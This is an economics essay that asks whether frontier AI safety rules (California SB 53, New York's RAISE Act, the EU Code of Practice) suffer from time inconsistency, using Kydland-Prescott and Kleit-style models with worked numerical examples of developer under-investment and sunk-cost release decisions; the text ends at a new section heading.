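# Is Frontier AI Safety Regulation a Time-Inconsistency Problem?

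## What time inconsistency means and what frontier AI rules require

Time inconsistency is a concept from the economics of government policy. A plan is time-inconsistent when it is the best one for a government to announce but no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes, even though the government's aims and information have not changed. In the meantime, people or firms have made decisions they cannot undo. If they foresaw this, they made those decisions expecting the government to drop its plan.

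Safety rules for frontier AI look like a candidate for time inconsistency. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and several governments now require them to manage and report the dangers of those models. A government may find such a rule worth announcing before developers invest (ex ante), while they can still change their plans, but unattractive to enforce after they invest (ex post), when they can't recover what they spent. The government would then have a reason to relax the rule by delaying, weakening, not enforcing or repealing it.

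If this diagnosis is right, and governments drop good rules under a temptation they could have foreseen, there is a case for commitment, meaning any arrangement that makes a government carry out an announced rule when it would later prefer not to. The case is much weaker if governments relax rules because the evidence has changed, or because voters have elected someone who never wanted the rule. Commitment also reduces discretion, which Buol and Vaughan (2003) point out is most valuable when policymakers face an uncertain environment, in *Rules vs. Discretion*, a short guide for lay readers from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Few things governments regulate are as uncertain as frontier AI, so binding a future government because of a mistaken diagnosis could do real damage.

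### Levees and patents

The idea of time inconsistency goes back to Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Their first example is a flood plain where it would be best overall if nobody built. The government would like to announce that it will never build dams and levees there. If people believed it, they would live elsewhere. But everyone can see that once enough houses stand on the plain, protecting them will be worth the cost. So people build houses there, and the army engineers then build the dams and levees.

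Suppose, for illustration, that living on the plain is worth 3 to the settlers, levees cost 10, and flooding would do 15 in damage to unprotected houses. With no houses, society's net benefit is zero. Once the houses exist, it is minus 7 with levees (3 less 10) and minus 12 without them (3 less 15), so the government builds levees. The settlers, who pay at most a small part of the cost, gain about 3. If they had been certain that the government would not build levees, they would have expected to lose 12 and stayed away. The government acts sensibly at every step, but society ends up at minus 7 instead of the zero it would have had if no one had settled there.

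As Kydland and Prescott note, a law against building on the flood plain would also have solved the problem, because it would have applied before there was anything to protect.

In Kydland and Prescott's patent example, the government is tempted to take away the return on a good investment, whereas on the flood plain it is tempted to be too generous to people who made a bad one. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly so that they will spend money on research. Once an invention exists, the monopoly only keeps its price up, and it is more efficient to let everyone copy it. But inventors who expected that would not invest. Kydland and Prescott see the same temptation in proposals of their day to tax the "excessive" profits of oil companies. The proposers were right that the tax would not change past decisions, but it would reduce the supply of oil later, because companies deciding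 whether to look for new sources would expect to be taxed the same way again. In AI, this temptation is expropriation after investment, in which a government tightens rules on developers who have already spent their money.

The paper became famous for its application to inflation. A central bank that has promised stable prices can lower unemployment for a while by creating more inflation than people expected. But people who understand the bank's incentives expect the inflation, so prices rise and unemployment doesn't fall. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written for the award of their Nobel prize, traces the central bank reforms that many countries began in the early 1990s to this research. The diagnosis of time inconsistency is attractive in other policy areas largely because it comes with a remedy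 that governments have tried.

### The condition in symbols

Kydland and Prescott work out the general case with two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ stand for the government's policy in each period, and x₁ and x₂ for the decisions of private people and firms. Social welfare is a function S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂). Private decisions follow two rules:

x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂)

x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂)

The problem comes from the π₂ in the first line, which is there because people deciding in the first period look ahead to policy in the second.

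Now take a government that chooses π₂ only when the second period arrives. By then x₁ is a fact. The government adjusts π₂ until a further small change would do no good:

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

The first term is the effect of policy on welfare by way of second-period decisions, and the second term is its direct effect. A government that fixes π₂ at the outset, with no chance to revise it, has one more thing to count:

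∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ + ∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁] = 0

The added term is the product of two factors. The first, ∂X₁/∂π₂, measures how much expected policy changes people's early decisions. The second, in brackets, measures how a change in those decisions affects welfare, both directly and through its effect on later decisions. The two equations agree only if one of the factors is zero, meaning either that expected policy does not affect early decisions or that those decisions do not affect welfare at the margin. Otherwise, the choice that is best after the fact differs from the best plan.

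The sign of the added term shows whether the government will later be tempted to do more or less than it planned. For flood protection, the product is negative because more protection leads people to build more houses on the plain, which reduces welfare. The best plan therefore has less protection than the government will later want to provide. Stronger patents encourage invention, which raises welfare, so the product is positive and the best plan has more patent protection than the government will later want to honour.

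For an AI safety rule, π₂ is the strictness of enforcement. If x₁ is safety investment, it is spending on testing, security and safeguards that makes it cheaper to comply later. When firms that expect strict enforcement invest more, and the investment benefits people outside the firm, the product is positive and a government that waits will enforce too little. Alternatively, x₁ could be capability investment, which is spending on chips, data centres and training. Expected strictness discourages that spending. If society wanted more of it, the product is negative and a government that waits will be too strict. If society would have been better off with less of it, the product is positive and a government that waits will again be too lenient. So we can't tell from the theory alone whether a government will be too strict or too lenient on AI. That depends on which investment responds more to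 the expected rule and on what the investment is worth to everyone else.

*"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey, 2003), a review of the literature the 1977 paper started, describes the two factors in words. Expectations about future policy must shape present private decisions, and those decisions must have an external effect, a consequence for people other than the decision-maker. Without the external effect, the bracket would be zero. Settlers who had to pay for their own levees would weigh the whole cost before they built, so a government promise would have nothing to correct.

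### What the theory takes for granted

Kydland and Prescott's result is surprising because it assumes a social objective that everybody agrees on and that does not change, and a policymaker who knows the size and timing of policy effects and considers the whole future at each step. The loss arises because no mechanism makes tomorrow's policymaker count the effect of tomorrow's policy on today's expectations. Kydland and Prescott write that it is "hard to fault a policymaker acting consistently", and that the loss does not come from short-sightedness.

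Stokey notes in a footnote that the harmony is partly an illusion, because the private agents have symmetric interests rather than identical ones. Each settler would like to be the one with the free levee. The assumption fits frontier AI even less well. The settlers are numerous and small, so none of them can sway the government alone, whereas frontier developers are few and each is large enough to consider how its own conduct will change what the government does.

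The term "time-inconsistent" is used in conflicting ways. Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" when it is the best choice at each moment given what has already happened, so building the levees is the consistent policy, and refusing to build them is the better but inconsistent one. Buol and Vaughan, whose version has the government paying disaster relief instead of building levees, call the bailout "time-inconsistent." Everyday usage tends to follow them and to mean a government that keeps changing its mind. The useful sense here is the original one, in which a time-inconsistent rule is a good rule that its own author will not want to keep.

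The argument also holds under uncertainty. Kydland and Prescott note that one can treat each decision as a function of what the parties will observe, so the plan specifies a response to each possible observation instead of a single action. A contingent rule states in advance how it will change depending on specified facts. A government that loosens such a rule on the terms it set at the start is carrying out its plan.

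### Three conditions

A safety rule for frontier AI is a time-inconsistency problem, in this sense, if three things hold:

1. The rule is the best one available when the government announces it.
2. The same government, with the same aims and information, prefers to drop the rule once developers have made choices they cannot reverse.
3. Developers expect this and act on it.

It is hard to show that a rule was the best policy when it was announced. People disagree about whether particular AI rules were ever good policy, and a government that drops a bad rule is correcting a mistake. A regulator can also promise something that no policy could deliver. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a regulator who wants to keep the risk from AI development under a ceiling and finish development by a deadline. What the regulator can promise depends on how productive safety research turns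 out to be. If the regulator cannot rule out productivity at half the model's central value, no rule guarantees both goals. If the regulator can rule out anything below 0.69 of that value, one of the rules guarantees both, but it gives up 13 percent of the services AI would provide to customers over five years. These are simulation results, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But they make it plausible that a regulator could announce a rule in good faith and drop it later because safety research was less productive than hoped. The regulator would then be responding to what it had learned, and a way to commit to the rule would not help.

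Time inconsistency differs from ordinary politics mainly in that the same government changes its preference. The officials themselves can change, and Stokey describes commitment as a way for a government to tie the hands of its successors. But the later officials must have the same goals as the earlier ones, and they must now prefer to drop the rule because of sunk investment, which developers cannot recover whatever the government does next. Stokey also suspects that many of the largest policy blunders come from incompetence or pressure by special interests rather than the classic time-consistency problem. So the fact that a government relaxed a rule is, by itself, weak evidence of time inconsistency.

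A government's temptation to abandon a policy causes a loss when people expect it to give in. If people believe the government won't protect houses built on a flood plain, they don't build there, and the temptation to protect them never arises. With patents, belief creates the temptation, because inventors who trust the government to protect their patents produce the inventions that it then wants to make free for everyone. AI safety rules are more like the flood plain. Developers who take a rule seriously prepare for it and can comply easily, so the government has little reason to relent. Enforcing a rule on developers who prepared for it therefore doesn't show that the government would have enforced it on developers who hadn't.

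Bank supervision resembles AI regulation more closely than flood control does, because its rules fall on firms. Buol and Vaughan imagine supervisors who say they will close any bank whose capital drops below 5 percent of its assets. Closing a bank means bearing the cost of liquidation, so supervisors with full discretion may let a bank below that threshold stay open. Bankers who expect leniency let their capital run down, which makes any closures more expensive. A 1991 United States law responded by requiring supervisors to take explicit action when capital falls below set thresholds. Safety investment would play the same role for AI developers as capital does for banks. Both are costly to maintain and make the rule cheaper to enforce, and firms skimp on them if they doubt the rule will be enforced.

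Research on AI regulation also discusses a different kind of commitment, which is easy to confuse with this one. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) treats regulation as a way for two companies to commit to each other. Each would invest more in safety if it could count on the other. A legal minimum makes that possible, and both can end up better off than with no rule. The model takes the legal minimum as given, so the government cannot waver. Over part of the range in the model, however, a weak minimum leads a general-purpose developer to invest less in safety than it would with no regulation. If this also holds when firms expect the government to water down a strong rule, that rule could be worse than no rule.

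### What the rules ask of developers

The main rules for frontier AI are in the European Union's AI Act, its accompanying Code of Practice, and state laws in the United States. The AI Act came into force in 2024. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety and security duties for the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

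The American laws centre on a published safety framework. California's *SB 53* (2025) requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations to write, publish and comply with one. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, and how it manages risks from using its own models internally. The statute does not set the thresholds, and the company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, explains that the state lets companies design their own risk management because they hold much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence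 for it and keeps the power to check.

That design matters for the argument. When a company writes the standard that binds it, the standard can loosen without any government relaxing anything.

Risk assessment is the next duty. California defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident could involve, for instance, help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, by default every three months. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal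 AI Model Use* (2026) finds that developers keep significant discretion over what goes into these internal-use reports, especially under the California and New York laws.

Incident reports are due quickly. California allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours when people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act to follow California's text closely, shortens the 15 days to 72 hours. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page. The European Code allows between 2 and 15 days, depending on severity.

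The state laws require the framework to describe how the company protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft or tampering. Signatories to the European Code go further and commit to adequate cybersecurity for their models and the physical infrastructure that holds them.

Limits on release are the least developed of the duties. California requires developers to describe how they review their assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, but leaves the decision to them. Signatories to the European Code set criteria for acceptable risk and commit to using them to decide whether to continue developing, selling or using a model (commitments reproduced in *AI Act Documents*). Two bills in the US House of Representatives from July 2026 propose further steps. The FRONTIER Act would add independent audits for the largest developers, according to Ripon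 Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026) describes a second bill, which would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

### Which duties need money years ahead

Time inconsistency requires irreversible choices made well before the rule applies, and these duties differ considerably in how much they involve such choices. There is little direct evidence on lead times, so what follows is partly judgement.

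Writing a framework and reporting incidents take staff, legal work and internal monitoring. A company could put most of this in place within months of a deadline, so firms are unlikely to make these duties too expensive for a government to enforce when the deadline arrives. Risk assessment costs more because someone has to build the tests and rebuild them as models improve, but a developer that is behind can still hire people and outside evaluators fairly quickly.

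Security is different when it involves buildings and hardware. A company can design protection into a data centre it is still planning, but it has to retrofit one it has already built, probably at greater cost and with some loss of service.

Safeguards that do not exist yet are the hardest case. A framework may commit a company to contain a model with some dangerous capability, and the company may need years of research before it can. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a regulator who must fix the share of computing power that goes to safety research before knowing how well the research will work. The rule has to stay within budget and meet a 12-month deadline under all 13 versions of the technology. In the simulations, development finishes by month 48 of a 60-month horizon. One of the fixed rules gives safety research a constant share of about 15 percent.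 *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* adds that more productive research later cannot undo a breach of the risk ceiling that happened before the learning began, so a developer that skipped the early work could not make up for it just by doing more in the final month.

A limit on release itself takes almost no preparation, but the safety work that would let a model pass takes years. A developer that had not done this work would have a finished, very expensive model that it could not sell, and the government would have to decide whether to keep it off the market. Of all the duties, a limit on release is most like the flood plain example, and current law mostly leaves it to the developers.

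## Why a rule becomes costly to enforce when firms have not invested in safety

How much a firm prepares for a rule depends on how likely it thinks enforcement is, and the cost of enforcement depends on how much firms have prepared. In *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, Kleit (1988) modelled this loop for standards that firms can meet cheaply only if they start well before the deadline.

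If a government always relents when firms are unprepared, firms never prepare, and no rule of this kind should work. Kleit argues that American carmakers did eventually install pollution controls because firms can't be sure who will decide whether to enforce the rule. A legislature sets a standard and creates a bureau to enforce it. The bureau always wants to enforce, because it answers to the legislators who fought for the standard. The chief executive cares about the whole country's welfare and would rather grant relief to an unprepared firm, but may be too weak or too busy to overrule the bureau. The firm knows only the probability, p, that the executive has the power to step in.

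### A single deadline

The firm first makes an improvement, F, at a cost of aF². The government then sets the standard, S, and the firm closes the remaining gap, H = S − F, at a cost of bH². Late work is usually more expensive, so b is normally larger than a. Each unit of improvement is worth v to society and nothing to the firm.

Because costs rise with the square of the amount, the cheapest plan does some of the work early and some late, and stops when one more unit would cost v either way:

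F* = v/2a

H* = v/2b

S* = F* + H* = F*(a + b)/b

The legislature sets the standard at S*, so the rule is the best one available when the government announces it.

Suppose that a = 1, b = 3 and v = 6. The best plan is 3 units of early work and 1 unit of late work, for a standard of 4. This plan costs 12 and is worth 24, a net gain of 12. Now suppose the firm has done no early work when the government decides whether to enforce the standard. Meeting the full standard would take 4 units of late work, which cost 48 and are worth 24, a net loss of 24. If the government grants relief, the firm does only the 1 unit of late work that is worth its cost, for a net gain of 3. An executive who favoured the standard at the outset now prefers to drop it, even though their aims have not changed.

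Relief is better than enforcement by b(F* − F)², so its advantage grows with the square of the shortfall in early work. In the example, the advantage is 27 if the firm has done none of this work, 6.75 if it has done half, and about 1 if it has done four fifths.

An executive who grants relief sets the standard at F + H*, which is whatever the firm has already done plus the worthwhile amount of late work. The firm therefore has to do the same late work however much it did early. If it is certain of relief, early work saves it nothing and it does none. If it is uncertain, it minimises its expected cost:

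p(aF² + bH*²) + (1 − p)(aF² + b(S* − F)²)

The first term is the cost with relief and the second is the cost with enforcement. Setting the derivative with respect to F to zero gives

aF = (1 − p)b(S* − F)

and solving for F, with S* replaced by F*(a + b)/b, gives

F = k(p)F*, where k(p) = (1 − p)(a + b)/(a + b(1 − p))

The function k(p) is the share of the optimal early investment that the firm makes when it expects relief with probability p. The share is 1 when relief is impossible and 0 when relief is certain. With a = 1 and b = 3, it is 0.8 when p is 0.5, and 0.5 when p is 0.8. So a firm that thinks relief is as likely as not still makes most of the early investment, because it would face high costs if it had invested little and the government enforced the standard.

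This firm is hedging. It takes the chance of relief as given and isn't trying to change it.

### Missing the standard on purpose

In Kleit's model, firms under-invest strategically when the standard applies in two successive periods, holding back so that enforcing the rule becomes too costly. If the executive grants relief in the first period, the firm learns that the executive has the power to do so. It then expects relief again and does no early work for the second deadline. An executive with this power therefore has a reason to let the bureau enforce the standard the first time, so that the firm still thinks relief is unlikely.

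In the example, the early work that the firm would skip in the second period has a net value of 9. An executive who weights the next period at 96 percent of the present counts that loss as 8.64. Relief today is worth 3(3 − F)², where F is the early work the firm has already done, and this equals 8.64 when F is about 1.3. The executive therefore grants relief, whenever it has the power to, if the firm has done 1.3 units or less, and enforces the full standard if the firm has done much more.

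A near miss is therefore a bad choice for the firm, because it pays for most of the early work and gets no relief. Kleit shows that the firm either does all the early work or misses by a wide margin. When p is 0.3, complying costs the firm 23.3 over the two periods and missing on purpose costs 26.8, so it complies. When p is 0.5, complying costs 22.7 and missing costs 21.3, so it misses on purpose and does 1.3 units of early work, 43 percent of the optimum. A firm that only hedged against the same even chance of relief would do 80 percent.

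Kleit calculated the highest value of p at which the firm still complies. A selection of the results:

| Cost of late work relative to early work (b/a) | Next period counts for 96% of the present | Counts for 58% | Counts for 19% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.545 | 0.411 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.443 | 0.333 | 0.159 |
| 10 | 0.426 | 0.321 | 0.149 |

At best, the rule holds only if the chance that a relief-granting executive is in charge stays below about 0.55. The limit is 0.20 or less when the government cares little about the next period, as it might just before an election. An executive who cares so little about the next period grants relief even for modest shortfalls, so the firm gives up little to get it. In the example, an executive who gives the next period only 19 percent of the weight of the present grants relief once the firm is about a quarter short.

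More expensive late work has two opposing effects, because it raises the cost of enforcing the standard for both the firm and society. In Kleit's results, the cost to society has the larger effect until late work is about six times as expensive as early work. Beyond that, the limit hardly changes.

The exact numbers depend on simplifying assumptions, including quadratic costs and a government that knows what compliance costs. Kleit also doubts one step in the solution, in which the executive chooses at random when the shortfall is in a narrow middle range. The finding that firms miss by a wide margin is more robust, because it requires only that an executive loses something by giving in and so won't do it for a small gain. One can also look for such wide misses in practice. Firms that are slightly behind at a deadline are probably having ordinary trouble, while firms that are very far behind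 might be holding back deliberately or might have found the task harder than anyone expected.

Kleit concludes that, to make such rules work, a government may have to be less "reasonable" and give the bureau more power. The published version, *Enforcing Time-Inconsistent Regulation* (Kleit, 1992), presents administrative procedures as a way to commit an agency to its mission.

### When several firms hold back together

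Kleit's model has one firm, although he argues that an industry of many identical firms would behave similarly. In *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, Gersbach and Glazer (1998, published in a journal in 1999) consider an industry whose firms can force a regulator to void a proposed rule by not making the irreversible investments that would have made it cheap to obey. An emissions tax alone may not solve this problem, but tradeable permits can. With permits, there is an outcome in which every firm invests and the government imposes the rule and has no reason to reverse it, even if the permits are cheap and no firm ever trades one.

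*Self-Financing Environmental Mechanisms* (Breitscheidel and Gersbach, 2005) gives a two-firm version that helps show why a tax can fail. Each firm can pay a fixed sum to eliminate its emissions, and the government sets the best tax after seeing how many have paid. A hold-up problem arises when both firms could afford to invest and society would be better off if they did, but a firm would lose money either by investing alone or by investing when its rival already has.

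Breitscheidel and Gersbach assume that the government can't punish firms for failing to invest, because a court could not verify the investment even if the regulator could see it. They give research and development as a clear example, since a firm can always say that it tried and failed.

Tradable permits work because they reward a firm for investing when others don't. *Correct (and misleading) arguments for using market based pollution control policies* (Karp 2008) compares them with fixed allowances in an industry of many small firms. If firms can't trade their allowances, investment by some makes investment more attractive to the rest, because it lowers the industry's costs and leads the regulator to set a tighter limit. There are then generally two stable outcomes, in which either every firm invests or none does, and a single firm can't tell which will occur. If firms can trade, each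 additional investor lowers the permit price, so investing is most profitable when few others have invested. The outcome with no investment is therefore no longer stable, and the industry settles at the level of investment that is best for society.

The permits need a quantity that one firm can reduce on another's behalf, such as tonnes of emissions. It is hard to see what that quantity would be in frontier AI, because containing one developer's dangerous model well doesn't make up for another developer's failure to contain a different one.

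A limit on release could also reward a developer that has done the safety work when its rivals haven't, because it can sell its model while they wait. Enforcing the limit would then do less harm to society, since customers could use that developer's model instead. Staying unprepared in order to get the rule relaxed would therefore work best if all the leading developers did it. They could do so without any agreement if each expected the others to be unprepared.

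### Holding back to avoid a stricter rule

Firms may also under-invest because they fear that success will bring tougher rules. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné (1995), in *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards*, illustrate it with prisoners of war. Prisoners who work hard at first show the camp authorities how much they can do, and the authorities then increase their workload. Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, studied the effect with an environmental regulator that can't commit to a standard and doesn't know how much the industry could achieve. If firms in the industry choose their investment jointly, they have a reason to invest too little.

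Kleit's firm wants to make a rule look too expensive to keep, and Yao's industry wants to avoid showing that a stricter rule would be affordable. Both invest too little, but the government faces a different temptation in each case. With the ratchet, it is tempted to respond to a cheaper safeguard by demanding more of it, which takes away the savings. This is expropriation after investment, applied to safety work. Kleit's formula for relief has the same effect on a small scale, because it sets the standard at F + H*, so a firm that did more early work gets a higher standard.

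The ratchet weakens when firms compete. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) models a regulator that sets a standard, then revises it after firms invest in cheaper ways to meet it. In the paper's simulations, a monopolist invests nothing if the regulator can't commit to a standard. Society then gets 83 percent of the possible gain from regulation, compared with 98 percent when the regulator can commit. With two competing firms, society gets 99 percent without commitment and 100 percent with it. A firm that invests can bring about a stricter standard that hurts its rival more than itself, so neither firm can risk holding back.

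DuPont, for example, benefited from stricter rules on CFCs, the refrigerants and propellants that damage the ozone layer, because it was ready for them. Puller describes how the company spent more than $400 million on substitutes while smaller producers lagged far behind, and how it supported the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased CFCs out.

A handful of firms compete fiercely in frontier AI, so Puller's duopoly model fits the industry better than his monopoly model. But his duopoly result depends on firms keeping the benefits of their own work. If a rival can use 80 percent or more of a firm's advance without paying for it, neither firm invests, and society gets about 91 percent of the possible gain. Some AI safety work is easy to copy, such as a published method of testing for dangerous capabilities, but a developer with a secure data centre keeps an advantage over rivals without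 one. Competition should therefore do more to protect investment in secure facilities than investment in shared research. Puller declines to generalise from his numbers, which are sensitive to the parameters.

Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné argue that governments can weaken firms' incentive to prepare by caring "too much too openly" about competitiveness. If a new standard takes effect only when the domestic industry is ready, firms have a reason to delay. With a fixed date, a government that worries about domestic industry will want to change the date if firms aren't ready. In their model, a government can keep one domestic firm working by threatening to regulate at an unpredictable moment and easing the threat as the firm makes progress. But the more the government values a successful domestic technology, the less often the firm makes the effort.

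### Safety work that cannot wait for the deadline

Applying Kleit's model to each duty on AI developers means asking how much more the work costs if a developer leaves it until the end. The difference is probably largest for protecting model weights from well-resourced states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes Security Level 5, a level of protection that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. The standard's first revision concentrates on measures that developers must plan years in advance, such as constructing facilities, buying hardware and building up their own capabilities.

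The security levels come from RAND, an American research organisation, whose 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* warned that if AI advanced rapidly, adequate security would require investments "starting today". In a conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) described a task force of about 40 people from across the industry that wants to give American developers the option of Security Level 5 within three years. Developers would then still have to adopt it.

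Suppose a government announced in 2026 that frontier developers must reach this level by 2030. A developer designing a data centre in 2027 would pay the extra cost of building in the protection if it expected the government to enforce the rule. If it didn't expect enforcement, it might leave the protection out, and by 2030 the site would be running and full of customers' work. The government could then shut the site for rebuilding, accept whatever protection the developer could add quickly, or postpone the deadline. The second option corresponds to H* in Kleit's model, the amount of late work that is still worth doing, and a sensible official might well settle for it.

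Kleit's firm can always meet the standard if it spends enough, but an AI developer whose safeguards still need research may not be able to get them in the last few months, however much it spends. Enforcement would then mean keeping the AI model off the market or restricting who can use it, much as carmakers that ran out of time to redesign their cars would have had to restrict which ones they sold. Both users and the developer would lose, and their losses would be larger the more the developer had invested in the model's capabilities.

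Effort is also harder to prove in research. A government might want to grant relief only to developers that had tried and failed, but Breitscheidel and Gersbach point out that outsiders can't easily verify research effort in general. A developer with no safeguard after three years may have worked on an unsolved problem or may have hardly worked on it, and its reports to the government could look similar in both cases. Relief meant for developers that had tried and failed would then also reward those that had deliberately done little.

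Kleit's assumptions may overstate the temptation to relax the rule. He gives every unit of safety the same value, so society loses only a modest amount when the government lowers the standard, but frontier AI rules aim to prevent catastrophes. In the numerical example, relief was better than enforcement by 27 when the firm had done nothing. If a lower standard also carried an expected loss from disaster of more than 27, the executive would enforce the rule even against that firm, and firms that understood this would prepare. Strategic under-investment is therefore a bigger worry for dangers that officials consider speculative or distant than for those they are convinced of. Much of the danger from frontier AI is still in dispute, so officials could easily underrate it when the deadline arrives.

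### Duties that are cheap to meet late

The model fits disclosure duties poorly because developers can meet them late at little extra cost. If the example keeps a = 1 and v = 6 but sets b to 0.1, so that late work is very cheap, the full plan is worth 99. If the firm has done no early work, enforcing the standard is still worth 89.1, and relief is worth 90. The executive gains only about 1 percent by giving in, which is hardly worth the loss of credibility.

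The American state laws consist mostly of such duties, so strategic under-investment by firms is unlikely to lead a state to relax them. The argument better fits requirements that governments have not yet imposed, such as a fixed level of security or a ban on releasing models without proven safeguards.

### Safety work that pays for itself

Kleit also assumes that the firm gains nothing from the work a standard requires, which is often untrue of AI safety. Customers want models that behave reliably, and a developer whose weights are stolen loses a valuable asset. Suppose each unit of early work in the example brings the firm 3 in extra sales, half its value to society. The firm would then do 1.5 units of early work, half the optimum, even if it were certain of relief. The advantage of relief over enforcement would fall from 27 to 6.75.

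Reputation is another private reason to invest. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety, describes reputational risk as often a key motive for safety measures where regulation is absent or still changing. But developers share part of that reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares a possible AI disaster to the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and argues that one such event could devastate the whole sector. A developer that pays to prevent such an event also protects its competitors, so each has a reason to spend too little and rely on the others. The same paper finds little sign that being unable to pay for the harm they cause makes the major developers careless.

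Low safety spending is therefore weak evidence that a developer plans to defeat a rule. A developer that free-rides on its rivals' caution would also spend too little, even if it never considered what the government will do later. But it would want the rule to hold, unlike a developer that is counting on the government to relax it. The two developers in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* would even pay for a rule that binds them both, as long as it cost less than they gained from it.

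## How money already spent on AI models changes what a government prefers

Developers can give a government reason not to enforce a rule by spending too little on safety. Spending heavily on an AI model can have the same effect, even if nobody intends it. Once a developer has trained a model, keeping it off the market doesn't recover the money spent on training. A government that would have preferred the developer never to start may therefore prefer to let people use the model once it exists.

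### A model worth releasing but not worth building

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A model costs C = 10 to build. Releasing it would bring society benefits of B = 14 and an expected harm of H = 8 (the possible damage multiplied by its probability). Building and releasing the model would leave society worse off by 4 (14 − 10 − 8 = −4), so the government's best policy is to announce that it will block the release. If developers believe the announcement, nobody builds the model and society neither gains nor loses.

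Suppose a developer builds the model anyway. The 10 spent on building it is gone whatever the government does. Releasing the model is now worth 6 (14 − 8) and blocking it is worth nothing, so a government that wants the largest net benefit for society approves it. The government still thinks the expected harm is 8 and still wishes the developer hadn't built the model.

The developer would earn 12 from release and bears none of the harm. It builds if 12 times the probability of approval is more than 10, so the probability has to be above 10/12, or about 83 percent. A developer that understands the government's position will estimate a higher probability than that, so it builds and society ends up at −4.

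Because this developer's profit margin is thin, a one-in-five chance that officials would actually block the model is enough to deter it from building. Enforcement has to be more certain to deter developers of more profitable models. A developer that expected to earn 30, perhaps by taking customers from its rivals, would build even if it saw only a 34 percent chance of approval.

In general, the model isn't worth building if H is more than B − C, and it is worth releasing once it exists if H is less than B. The temptation to relax the rule arises only when both are true:

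B − C < H < B

Here, that means an expected harm between 4 and 14.

| Expected harm | Value before building | Value of release once the model exists | Best rule, and whether it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2 | +12 | Allow it, and nothing changes later |
| 8 | −4 | +6 | Block it, but the government later prefers release |
| 20 | −16 | −6 | Block it, and the government still prefers to block |

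The width of the range is C, the money the developer can't get back. If the model had cost 1 to build, the government would be tempted only when the expected harm was between 13 and 14. As models become more expensive relative to their benefits, the range covers more cases.

### Catastrophic harms and uncertain ones

If a model is dangerous enough, there is no time inconsistency. When the expected harm is 20, for example, blocking the model is the right choice both before and after the developer spends the money. The government therefore needs no help to keep its rule, and a developer that sees this won't build the model.

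Catastrophic risks often fall into this category, though not always. Suppose the units are billions of dollars and the harm is a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The model is worth building if the probability of catastrophe is below 0.4 percent, and worth releasing once it exists if the probability is below 1.4 percent. Between those figures, a government would be tempted to release a model that was not worth building. For a catastrophe costing $100 trillion, the range is 0.004 to 0.014 percent. Officials who thought such a disaster had even a one-in-a-thousand chance would block the model however much it had cost. If they released it, the likelier explanation is not the money already spent but that they doubted the danger, or gave little weight to people in other countries or later generations.

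However, nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe to a hundredth of a percent. When an expensive model has already been built, an official choosing between a low estimate and a high one may find the low one more persuasive. That would be biased judgement rather than time inconsistency, but the two would look much the same to an outside observer.

Uncertainty about the harm can also make a rule easier to keep, if testing resolves it before release. Suppose the expected harm of 8 comes from a 10 percent chance that the model would do 80 in damage and a 90 percent chance that it would do none. With a perfect test, the best plan is to build the model and release it only if it passes. This plan is worth 2.6 (0.9 × 14 − 10), and a 90 percent chance of approval is enough for the developer to build. The government needs no further commitment to keep this contingent rule, because after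 the test it will still want to release a safe model and block a dangerous one.

A weaker test may not justify building the model. If the test catches a share d of dangerous models and never fails a safe one, the plan is worth −4 + 6.6d, because one model in ten is dangerous and catching one saves society 66 (80 in damage less 14 in benefits). The test has to catch about 61 percent of dangerous models before building is worthwhile. If it catches half, society would be better off without the project, but releasing a model that had been built and passed would still be worth about 9.8. The government would then approve the model even though the test wasn't good enough to justify building it.

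### Safeguards that developers can add after training

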